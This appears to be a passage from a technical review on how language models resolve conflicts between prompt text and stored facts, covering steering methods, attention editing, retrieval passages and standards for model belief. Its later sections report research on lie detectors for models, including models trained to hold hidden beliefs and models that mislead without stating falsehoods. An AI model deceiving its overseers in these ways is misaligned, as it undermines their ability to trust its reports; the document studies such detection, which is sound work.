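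*Where Knowledge Collides* applied the two-run method to contradictions between two facts stored in the weights. Amplifying or suppressing heads worked better when the researchers edited only the heads that supported one of the two answers. Fouilhé and colleagues infer from Li and colleagues' work that editing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

### Steering vectors

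Steering vectors don't require choosing attention heads, but Farahani and colleagues' evidence that copying is easier to induce than recall also needs checking. The table shows the highest success rates for three models on two question sets, PopQA and EntityQuestions. Three of the numbers differ between the text and the caption to the main results, so the table gives both versions.

| Model | Change | PopQA | EntityQuestions |
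|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | To recall | 66% | 53% (caption), 42% (text) |
| Gemma 2 2B | To copying | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma 2B | To recall | 74% (caption), 73% (text) | 74% |
| T5Gemma 2B | To copying | 46% (caption), 54% (text) | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | To recall | 25% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 1B | To copying | 15% | 17% |

The caption and the text also disagree about what the copying rows measure. The caption describes them as rates of copying after steering, while the text describes them as how often the unsteered models recalled the fact. If the caption's description is right, recall reached a higher rate than copying in every model, whichever version of the disputed numbers is used.

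The tenfold difference between the factors for copying (−3) and recall (30) is also less precise than it looks. The researchers tried only 1, 3, 30 and 100 in each direction, so recall might have worked at 10. The factors multiply a vector that differs from layer to layer. In the two larger models, the best layer for steering towards recall was earlier than the best layer for steering towards copying. If the vector is shorter there, the edit for recall is less than ten times as large as the edit for copying.

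The prompt favoured copying, because it told the models to copy the shortest exact answer from the context whenever there was one. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have influenced the mechanism they studied. The instruction reinforces a vector that encourages copying and works against one that restores recall. Repeating the experiment with a neutral instruction, and with one to answer from memory, would show how much of the imbalance remains.

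### Controls with one direction or a few features

Farahani and colleagues compare their method with two others that act on a model's internal vectors. Minder, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned models on a task that required them to answer either from the context or from prior knowledge. They then found a single direction in one layer that controls the choice. With u as a vector of length 1 along that direction, one can set the stream's coordinate to a chosen value c:

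x → x + (c − u · x) · u

A steering vector adds the same amount regardless of the coordinate's starting value, so a prompt whose coordinate already strongly favours the context may need a larger factor. Setting the coordinate gives every prompt the same value and leaves all other directions unchanged. If one direction is enough, the choice between sources is simpler at that layer than one would expect from the long lists of heads, although many heads may help produce or respond to the coordinate. The fine-tuning complicates the interpretation because training a model to switch between sources on instruction could strengthen or create such a direction.

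SpARE, a method by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates an internal vector as a sum of a small number of learned features:

x ≈ β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + β_k v_k

Each v is a fixed direction and each β is the strength of that feature on the current prompt. Zhao and colleagues look for features whose strength correlates with whether the model uses the context or its memory, and change those strengths to favour one source. This method can account for more than one direction, but the result depends on how well the autoencoder separates the vector into features. A feature may also correlate with the model's choice of source without the model using it.

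According to Farahani and colleagues, both methods control the general choice of source, while their own method can make a model attend more or less to particular words. When they applied a steering vector to Gemma at the tokens of the false answer, attention to those tokens fell in later layers and attention to the subject rose. Applying the same vector at the subject or the last token had no comparable effect.

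The next layer's corrections could affect all of these methods. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on one layer can't separate features that last from features that the next layer is about to cancel. They also suggest that this is why researchers sometimes have to raise a feature to ten times its highest normal strength before the output changes. They didn't test either idea, but researchers could do so by using the next layer's measured responses to compare edits along directions that it cancels with edits along directions that it leaves alone.

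## Working with retrieved passages instead of single sentences

In the iPhone prompt, the false answer is one token at one known position. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a collection of documents and put what they find into the prompt, and this text is much messier. A retrieved article might mention Google four times, once as "the search company", and also mention Apple as a competitor. It might be about a different phone, or contradict the next article. Measuring the logit gap at one position and editing one attention entry doesn't cover these cases.

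### Relevance

The model's answer also depends on whether the passage seems to address the question. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) studies this in Atlas, a model trained together with a search component. Its encoder reads the question and the passage, and its decoder writes the answer. The table shows how Atlas answered "What is the capital of Sweden?" after each of six sentences.

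| Claim in the context sentence | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's capital | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan is the capital (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan became famous in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan became famous (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Milan became Italy's capital | Stockholm | 0.64 |

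The fourth sentence doesn't mention a capital, yet Atlas answered "Milan" with near certainty. In these examples, the word "Sweden" affected the answer more than the claim that Milan was the capital did.

A larger experiment found less of a difference. Farahani and Johansson kept about 1,250 questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a context sentence, and replaced the answer in the sentence with a false one of the same type. They then added noise to the vectors for the subject or for the words that express the relation, and restored one part of the model at a time, as Meng and colleagues had done. The subject and the relation contributed about equally to the false answer's lead. Their positions mattered most in early layers, and the position of the false answer mattered more in later layers. Farahani and Johansson conclude that Atlas first evaluates the relevance of the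 context and then copies from it.

Farahani and Johansson found that MLP blocks had larger effects on copying than attention blocks did, with the largest effects at the answer's own position, where the word is already present. The results for GPT-2 small concern the last position, which can get "Google" only through attention, so the two findings need not conflict.

The researchers repeated the tests on documents retrieved by Atlas's search component. The answer's position again mattered most for copying, and the subject's position again mattered for relevance. They kept only documents that mentioned the subject and the answer once each, so the tests didn't cover repeated mentions. They also caution that Atlas learned from passages of varying quality, and that an ordinary model with text pasted into its prompt may behave differently.

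In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six ordinary chat models on 6,557 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. The models answered without a passage, with a correct passage, with a version of the correct passage in which a language model had replaced the answer throughout, or with a passage about something else. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models.

| Model | No passage | Correct passage | False passage | Irrelevant passage |
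|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 40.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 30.1% | 29.3% |

For the Qwen model, an irrelevant passage did as much harm as a false one. Llama 3 8B lost 35 points with a false passage and 13 with an irrelevant one, so part of the 35-point loss may come from the extra text interfering with recall rather than from answers that followed the false passage.

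### Scoring an answer of several tokens

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log P(answer) = Σ_t log P(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Suppose the memorised answer is "Boston", with a probability of 0.3, and the context answer is "New Delhi". The model gives "New" a probability of 0.4, but mostly as the start of "New York", and "Delhi" has a probability of only 0.05 after "New". The context answer is ahead by 0.4 to 0.3 if only the first token is scored, but far behind, by 0.02 to 0.3, if the whole answer is scored.

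The logit lens can also score whole answers, but each candidate needs its own run, in which the experimenter adds the answer to the prompt and decodes the position before each of its tokens. The readings have to be log-probabilities. Subtracting logits worked for Google and Apple because they shared the same softmax total, but the total after "New" differs from the total at any other position. Summing over tokens can also obscure the timing, since Gupta and colleagues found that the later tokens of an answer become readable in earlier layers than the first one. It therefore helps to plot separately the first token on which the candidates differ.

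Longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so in one measure Liu and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the answer's tokens. This can favor long answers too much. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95 has a total probability of 0.09, but its average log-probability is higher than that of a one-token answer with a probability of 0.4. Reporting both the total and the average would reveal such cases.

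They also measure how much a passage C helps with a question Q:

gain = log P(answer | Q, C) − log P(answer | Q)

When the gain is measured for the correct answer, a false passage should usually make it negative. None of these formulas accounts for paraphrases, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each written answer with the accepted variants in the dataset.

### Adding up attention over a span

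For a passage, the natural measure of attention is the sum of a head's weights over all the positions in a span. If "Google" appears four times with weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the head gives it 0.4 in total. Blocking only the first mention before the softmax increases the other weights by a quarter, so the remaining three mentions receive 0.25 instead of 0.2. The experimenter therefore has to find every mention, including paraphrases, and cover them all in the edit.

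Even the full sum doesn't show what a head writes. In Gema and colleagues' Eiffel Tower example, where the right answer is "Yuki", one head gives the tower an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to Yuki's logit, while another gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3. Their method averages these logit contributions over the answer's tokens, so it works for answers of any length.

The selected heads also mattered on tasks that weren't used to find them. Replacing the queries of the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which hides facts in long texts. Doing the same to random heads changed these scores by at most 0.05. In the Gemma and OLMo models, this method chose better heads than attention-based methods on some benchmarks but not others.

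### Whether a passage replaces recall

*From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a passage contains the answer, models take a shortcut by relying on the passage and barely use their stored facts. The team tested Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had used with GPT-2 XL. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a short passage that stated the right answer exactly once.

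Blocking the last position's attention to the answer in the passage lowered the answer's probability by up to 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2. Blocking its attention to the subject in the question lowered the probability by less than 5%. Geva and colleagues, who tested other models without a passage, had found drops of up to 60% from blocking attention to the subject.

This is good evidence that the models used the passage, but weaker evidence that they didn't use memory. The passage and the weights supplied the same answer, so blocking one might change little because the other was enough. The passage also named the subject, which gave the models a second place to recall the fact from. Jin and colleagues had found signs of such recall in GPT-2 XL, when "France" in a false sentence helped the model answer Paris.

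Wadhwa and colleagues also added noise and restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, using 50 prompts. In Llama 2, the average effect of a restoration fell from 0.2 without a passage to 0.0375 with one. But when there was a passage, they added noise to all of it as well as to the subject. Restoring a single position repairs a smaller part of this larger damage, so the effect could shrink even if the model used its stored facts just as much.

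A follow-up, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), extended the tracing to more than 1,200 facts and again found a smaller effect at the subject. It tested the same two models on passages that GPT-4 wrote. It left longer passages, larger models and a real search system to future work.

### Detecting answers that the passage doesn't support

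A model's answer can also contradict an accurate passage. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) combines attention patterns with the logit lens to detect such answers and other statements that the passage doesn't support. The method computes two scores for every token the model generates.

The external context score starts from the 10% of passage tokens to which a head attends most. The method averages their last-layer vectors, giving e, and computes the cosine similarity between e and the last-layer vector x_n of the position being scored:

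ECS = (e · x_n) / (‖e‖ ‖x_n‖)

The parametric knowledge score uses the lens just before and just after an MLP block. It measures how far the block changes the lens's probabilities, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

PKS = JSD(P_before, P_after)

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on supported responses than on unsupported ones. Late MLP blocks had higher parametric scores on the unsupported ones. ReDeEP uses a weighted sum of the two scores to flag suspicious responses. Sun and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random unsupported response above a random supported one (0.5 is guessing). For three Llama models on two datasets, the better of ReDeEP's two versions reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84, beating the best competing method by 0.015 to 0.12.

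The scores are useful for detection, but their names are misleading. An MLP block that raises the probability of "Google" from 50% to 90% gets a high parametric score, even though it has strengthened the answer from the passage. For a conflict experiment, the change in the logit gap across the block would be more informative, because it shows which answer the block strengthened relative to the other.

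Sun and colleagues also tested for causation. Adding noise to the attention of copying heads, or amplifying the late MLP blocks, reduced the likelihood of supported responses more than the same changes did elsewhere in the model. They conclude that the heads usually attended to the right text, and that the model more often lost the information later. If so, increasing attention to the passage would fix only the smaller part of the problem. Their edit, AARF, scales up the entire output of the copying heads and scales down the late MLP blocks, but only at tokens that the detector flags. They report that AARF reduced unsupported statements "to a certain extent", as judged by GPT-4o.

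Liu and colleagues use the same two scores for a harder task, telling correct passages from false ones. They subtract a rescaled parametric score from the context score and report that the result separates the two kinds of passage much better than asking the models how confident they are. But a model that copied false passages as faithfully as correct ones would produce similar scores for both, so the method works only to the extent that the model already treats them differently.

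They also trained classifiers on lens readings, such as the rank of the output token at each layer, to predict whether an answer given without a passage was right. For Llama 2 13B, the classifier was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 59.9% when the model rated its own answer. For Llama 3 8B, the model's own rating was slightly more accurate than the classifier, with 78.9% compared with 78.2%.

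### Steering attention towards a passage

Ortu and colleagues edited two attention entries in GPT-2 small. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, edit whole spans with a method called PASTA. The user highlights part of the prompt, and the method scales down the attention to everything else in selected heads. If G is the set of highlighted positions, then

A_ij → A_ij / C_i for j in G

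A_ij → α · A_ij / C_i for every other j

C_i = Σ_(j in G) A_ij + α · Σ_(j not in G) A_ij

With α at 0.01, a span that held 10% of a head's attention ends up with 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%. Each row of attention weights still adds up to one, so every weight stays between 0 and 1, whereas the fivefold edit of GPT-2 small could push a weight above 1. The highlighted tokens' weights also stay in the same proportion to one another.

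However, the edit is far less local, because it applies to every reading position from the start of the span onwards. In a 300-token prompt with a highlighted sentence at tokens 101 to 130, it changes about 40,000 entries per head, and Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. A changed answer therefore shows that the highlighted text can control the output, but gives little evidence about which connection was responsible.

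To choose the heads, they steered each one alone on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked highly on every task. On a task that required answers in JSON, steering every head in LLaMA-7B worked worse than steering none.

Only one of the four test tasks involved a factual conflict. Two others measured whether the model followed an instruction, and the third asked for a person's occupation after a biography. The conflict task's prompts took the form "Previously, [old fact], but currently, [new fact]", followed by a question, with the new fact highlighted. With highlighting, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.8% of cases for LLaMA-7B, up from 58.5%, and in 99.5% for GPT-J, up from 42.1%. The heads for these tests were chosen using the other three tasks, so their selection didn't rely on conflict examples.

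The prompt states both answers, so these results don't show that PASTA overrides the model's stored facts. PASTA turns down attention to the rest of the prompt, which also stops the model from copying the old answer. Omitting the old fact from the prompt would separate the two explanations. The score also doesn't account for any third answer.

Steering can also make answers less accurate. When the heads were chosen using the JSON task itself, GPT-J wrote valid JSON 91.5% of the time, up from 28.8%, but gave the right occupation 18.6% of the time, down from 25.1%.

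PASTA needs a user to highlight the right text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, automate this step. Their method, AutoPASTA, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to copy the sentence that best supports an answer.
2. Find the closest match to its reply among the sentences of the passage.
3. Ask the question again while steering attention towards that sentence.

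They tested it on questions with background passages from the Natural Questions and HotpotQA datasets. For Llama 3 70B, the share of exactly correct answers was on average 8.99% higher than with a two-step prompt that had the model quote the key sentence first. They didn't construct conflicts with stored facts, so the gain may come largely from finding the right sentence among distracting ones.

One of the examples does look like a conflict. The passage says that the Continental Congress passed a resolution asserting independence on July 2, 1776, and issued the Declaration two days later. When asked when Congress voted to adopt the Declaration, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna answered July 4. With steering, it answered July 2, which the dataset counts as correct. But the model could have either recalled July 4 from memory or worked it out from the passage by adding two days to July 2. Congress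 did adopt the Declaration's text on July 4, so steering may have replaced a better answer with the one the dataset counts as correct.

Both methods need access to the full attention pattern, which FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention efficiently, never stores. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this by editing the key vectors of the highlighted tokens before the model computes attention. In its simplest form, their method, SEKA, is

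k_j → k_j + g · P · k_j

which adds g · (q_i · P k_j) / √d to the attention score, where q_i is the query, d is the length of the vectors and g sets the strength. The matrix P keeps only directions associated with relevance. The researchers found these by comparing a passage's keys when the prompt's question was about the passage with its keys when it was not. SEKA adds about 0.03 seconds per example, compared with 1.03 for PASTA.

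The researchers report better results than strong baselines on PASTA's tasks, including the one with an old and a new fact, so the doubt about copying applies here too. They also highlighted the middle of long prompts, where models often overlook information, and report that this reversed the usual pattern of better recall at the start and end. This second experiment tests whether a model can find information in the prompt when no stored fact conflicts with it.

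### What carries over from one-sentence prompts

The table compares the main findings from short prompts with the evidence from passages. Some of that evidence comes from passages written by experimenters, which are usually cleaner than retrieved ones.

| Finding from short prompts | Evidence from passages | Still to test |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement often displaces the memorised answer | Accuracy fell in all six models that Liu and colleagues gave rewritten documents | False documents that no experimenter rewrote |
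| Copying depends mainly on the position of the answer | Farahani and Johansson confirmed it on fetched documents | Documents that repeat or paraphrase the answer |
| A small share of heads does much of the retrieval | Gema and colleagues confirmed it on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Texts that contradict a stored fact |
| Editing heads can restore the memorised answer | The two-run method of Li, Chen and Tong worked on misleading paragraphs | Fetched passages, and several at once |
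| The logit gap opens in the second half of the network | Fouilhé and colleagues found this with 128 tokens of unrelated filler | Passages that support the false answer at length |
| Some heads suppress the copied answer | None of these studies | Passages of any kind |

Copy suppression is the largest omission, since the most successful edit in GPT-2 small depends on it. If a passage mentioned "Google" four times, a suppressing head would have to divide its attention among the mentions, and multiplying one of those weights by 5 might do much less than it did in the iPhone prompt. An experimenter could multiply the weights of all four mentions and check whether "Apple" still ranks above "Google".

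Disagreement between passages is also largely untested. If one article credits Google with the iPhone, another credits Samsung, and the model has memorised Apple, there are three logit gaps to measure instead of one, one for each pair of answers. Suppressing "Google" might then produce "Samsung" instead of the memorised answer. The template with an old and a new fact comes closest to this case, but it marks which fact is current, which conflicting articles often don't do.

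## Choosing a standard for belief

A conflict experiment can give evidence of four different things, all of which people tend to describe as the model knowing or believing something. A request to play along with a false premise shows how they differ. Suppose a user asks a chat model for a story set in a world where Google developed the iPhone, then asks who makes the phone in that world.

| What an experiment may find | Evidence for it | Likely result for the story |
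|---|---|---|
| Information stored in the weights | The model gives the answer when nothing in the prompt supplies it | Apple |
| Information decodable at a layer | A lens or probe recovers the answer from an internal vector | Google, Apple or both, depending on the layer |
| The answer given | The text that the model writes | Google |
| A state the model treats as true | The same state also guides other answers and decisions that depend on the fact | Apple, if the model would still send the owner of a broken iPhone to Apple |

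Information can be stored in a model, or decoded from it, without being something the model believes. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares such information to animal tracks in snow, which carry information about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing about it. A model can also represent a claim without believing it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) treats supposition as a separate attitude from belief. Someone can suppose that it is raining, and work out that the match would then be cancelled, without believing that it is raining. The model may represent the story's claim that "Google developed the iPhone" as a supposition.

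An answer can also differ from belief because people sometimes say a sentence without asserting it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which sound absurd as sincere statements. The models accepted these sentences more often when the speaker was only reading the first half from a worksheet. The average increase was 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it. So the models distinguish asserting from reciting when they judge other speakers, though their reasoning traces suggest that they mostly recalled a rule about such sentences. The experiment doesn't show whether a model is asserting or reciting when it writes "Google".

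### Four criteria for a belief-like state

The last row of the table needs a standard for belief. Researchers can infer whether a person thinks rain or snow is more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read and change all of its weights and activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look inside the model for a representation of truth, a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They consider such a representation more or less belief-like depending on how well it meets four criteria.

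Accuracy comes first because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. To test accuracy, an experimenter decodes the representation on settled facts that the model should have learned, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and checks that most of the readings are right. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided against it because it's hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably accept after training on much of the internet. A model can be accurate on a suitable set of facts and still hold some false beliefs, such as an outdated one about the world champions.

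Coherence means that the readings fit together. If the probability for "Apple developed the iPhone" is 0.9, the probability for "Apple did not develop the iPhone" should be about 0.1, and rewording either sentence should barely change its probability. The same decoder should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If the readings for equivalent sentences differ widely, we can't say what the model believes about the world. Perfect coherence isn't necessary, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

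The criterion of uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. To test this, an experimenter could fit a probe on statements about cities and apply it, unchanged, to statements about companies. A direction that stood for "true" in one subject and "false" in the other would fail. Researchers want uniformity because they want to read beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

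Finally, the model has to use the representation, as people use beliefs to decide what to do. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to somebody going out in the rain. The experimenter pushes the internal vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. In other cases, an experimenter who doesn't know what the model is trying to do can't say which output should change, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs but would write different things.

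Uniformity is the easiest of the four criteria to criticize. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that what counts as uniform depends on the available techniques, so a better probe could make a scattered set of states count as a belief-like representation even though the model hasn't changed. They also accept that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. The criterion therefore seems to measure how useful it is for researchers to speak of belief, which was part of their aim, rather than whether the model has beliefs.

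### Truth probes and the word "not"

The criteria grew out of a failed search by the same two researchers, who tested two kinds of truth probe on LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). The first kind, which Azaria and Mitchell had introduced, was a small neural network trained on sentences labeled true or false. Its only input was the model's vector at the end of each sentence.

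Levinstein and Herrmann used seven sets of sentences, on subjects such as animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained probes on six sets and tested them on the seventh, keeping the best of ten probes each time. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. They then negated sentences from two of the sets, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

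| Test sentences | Training sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The six other sets | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | The six other sets | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | All seven sets and negated companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | The six other sets | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | The six other sets | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
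| Negated companies | All seven sets and negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, since it would have been wrong wherever it was right on the originals. A probe that handled negation properly would have scored 82%, and the actual scores lie between the two. Probes trained on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies scored only slightly above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

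The second kind of probe needs no labels. Burns and colleagues had proposed training it on pairs consisting of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻, in a method called Contrast-Consistent Search. If p is the probability that the probe assigns, training minimises the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every sentence 0.5. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it makes both terms zero, and if half the sentences are true, it is right half the time.

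The probes on LLaMA came close to sorting sentences by whether they were negated. At layer 60, they gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. Their accuracy at telling true sentences from false ones was between 50% and 57% across all training runs. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the vectors to hide which sentence of a pair was negated, but the same rescaling didn't stop these probes from detecting negation. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that a better version might.

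They think a deeper problem would remain, because many properties behave like truth in this test. For any property P, such as being widely believed,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe for "true and widely believed" can therefore be as consistent as a probe for truth. Labels don't separate the two either, because researchers can confidently label only settled statements, and most of those are widely believed. In a conflict experiment, a probe that scores Apple above Google could be responding to the truth or to what most people think.

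A probe's readings may be accurate without reflecting what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine somebody whose uncle always gets the stock market wrong. This person can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. A probe could turn a model's internal states into correct answers in the same way.

The standard chosen for belief matters for claims that models lie. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) report that earlier work had found that probes sometimes disagree with a model's answers and tend to be more accurate, which led some researchers to conclude that the model knew better than it said. The paper examines whether the disagreement could arise in other ways. Similarly, if a man's relative makes better forecasts than he does, that doesn't show that he is hiding anything.

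Levinstein and Herrmann tested only two methods on one model, and they don't conclude that LLaMA has no beliefs. Their results show that a probe can pass an accuracy test, or the limited coherence test that Burns and colleagues used, without finding a representation of truth.

### Later probes

Researchers have largely fixed the failure on negated sentences. *Truth is Universal* addresses it and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex, realistic lies with 95% accuracy.

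Role-play is a harder test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This comparison is fairer because a probe could succeed just by detecting the character if all the false answers came from a conspiracy theorist and all the true ones from an ordinary assistant.

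These results apply to the story about Google's iPhone. When a probe marks "Google developed the iPhone" as true during the story, it may be detecting a premise that the model treats as true only within the story.

Testing a lie detector properly requires a model that says one thing and is known to believe another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and in their behaviour on new tasks. Detectors based on internal vectors or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about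 what a model believes.

A perfect detector of false statements would still miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, someone who answers "Google makes phones" when asked who developed the iPhone has said something true, but may leave the listener thinking Google developed it.

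### States that answer to truth

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. If I imagine that I am head chef at a French restaurant, my imagining isn't defective just because I'm not one. But if I believe it, my belief is defective because it is false, however much it helps my confidence in the kitchen.

On this account, a model trained only to predict text probably has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. The function of those states is to help predict the next token, so a simplified and false picture of the world would be an improvement if it predicted the text better. Training can change this by rewarding truthful answers, as some training on human feedback does. Connecting the model to a camera or training it on text chosen because it was true might also change this.

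GPT-2 small and the Pythia models have none of these features. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, these models have no belief about whether Apple or Google developed the iPhone, whatever the lens shows at any layer. The chat model in the story might have one.

For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of credence, or strength of belief. The experimenter asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "sure") and of all the ways of dissenting:

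credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If the model assents with probability 0.3, dissents with probability 0.1 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues point out that this measure fails for models that lie. It would also be unreliable in the story, where a "yes" about Google might be part of the game rather than a sign of what the model believes.

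They object to their own account that human raters reward what the raters believe to be true rather than what is true, and reply that human perception raises a similar problem. Their distinction between text chosen for its truth and text that merely happens to be true faces a more damaging objection. Two teams could train identical models on the same text, one team choosing it for its truth and the other for its low price. On their account, only the first model could have beliefs, although both would have the same weights and give the same answers. No lens, probe or edit could detect the difference, and knowing about it wouldn't help anyone predict what either model does.

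Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system's goal doesn't tell us how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth because it helped them reproduce. A model could likewise come to track the truth because that helps it predict text, and they think this could be enough for belief. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a true picture of the world may help with prediction but deny that this makes the picture a belief. The two groups disagree about what belief requires, so better measurements alone won't settle the question.

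### A log of attitudes

Chalmers wants interpretability research to produce what he calls a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes to complete claims. A log for the story might contain "Suppose: Google developed the iPhone" and "Judge: Apple developed the iPhone". A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

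Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a neural network would hold in its weights, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment and would appear in its activations. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. So even if a lens found no trace of Apple while the model was telling the story, the model could still have a dispositional belief about Apple.

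Many theories say a state gets its content from the information it carries, its use, or both. A state carries information about cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present, and its use is what it causes. Probes mainly test for information, while causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, mainly tests for use. Chalmers notes that such results can be fragile. For example, after an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't lead it to name the Eiffel Tower. The edit works in only one direction, so it hasn't installed the full belief.

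Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by allowing for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat would have a representation of the temperature and a goal. This makes the project easier to begin, but an entry in the log may then not describe a belief in the ordinary sense.

The same computation may fit several logs, which is a bigger difficulty. When GPT-2 small continues the iPhone prompt with "Google", a log could record a belief about Google, a supposition, or only a goal of repeating the sentence. Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on use often leave such matters open and that nobody has a complete theory yet. Further tests could rule out some logs, but if more than one passed every test, the choice between them would reflect the interpreter's preferences. Chalmers also suggests that a model whose verdict changes with the prompt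 makes different judgements at different times, which would naturally describe Qwen3-14B's answers about capitals.

### Belief inferred from behaviour

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, assess belief from a model's behavior, without examining its internals. If a model acts as though it has a degree of belief in a claim, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about that claim. They tested this in three settings: deciding whether to screen patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases, and for each case they asked a model for three probability judgements and 13 decisions.

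Many of the decisions had equivalent versions. A model might learn that it should act if the probability that a player is the werewolf is above one third, that missing a werewolf is twice as bad as a false accusation, or that a bet wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one if not. Anyone who thinks the probability is 0.4 should act in all three cases. The bet, for example, has an expected gain of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points.

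Smolin and Wilder represent the degree of belief by a number z between 0 and 1, and assume for each yes/no decision that

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

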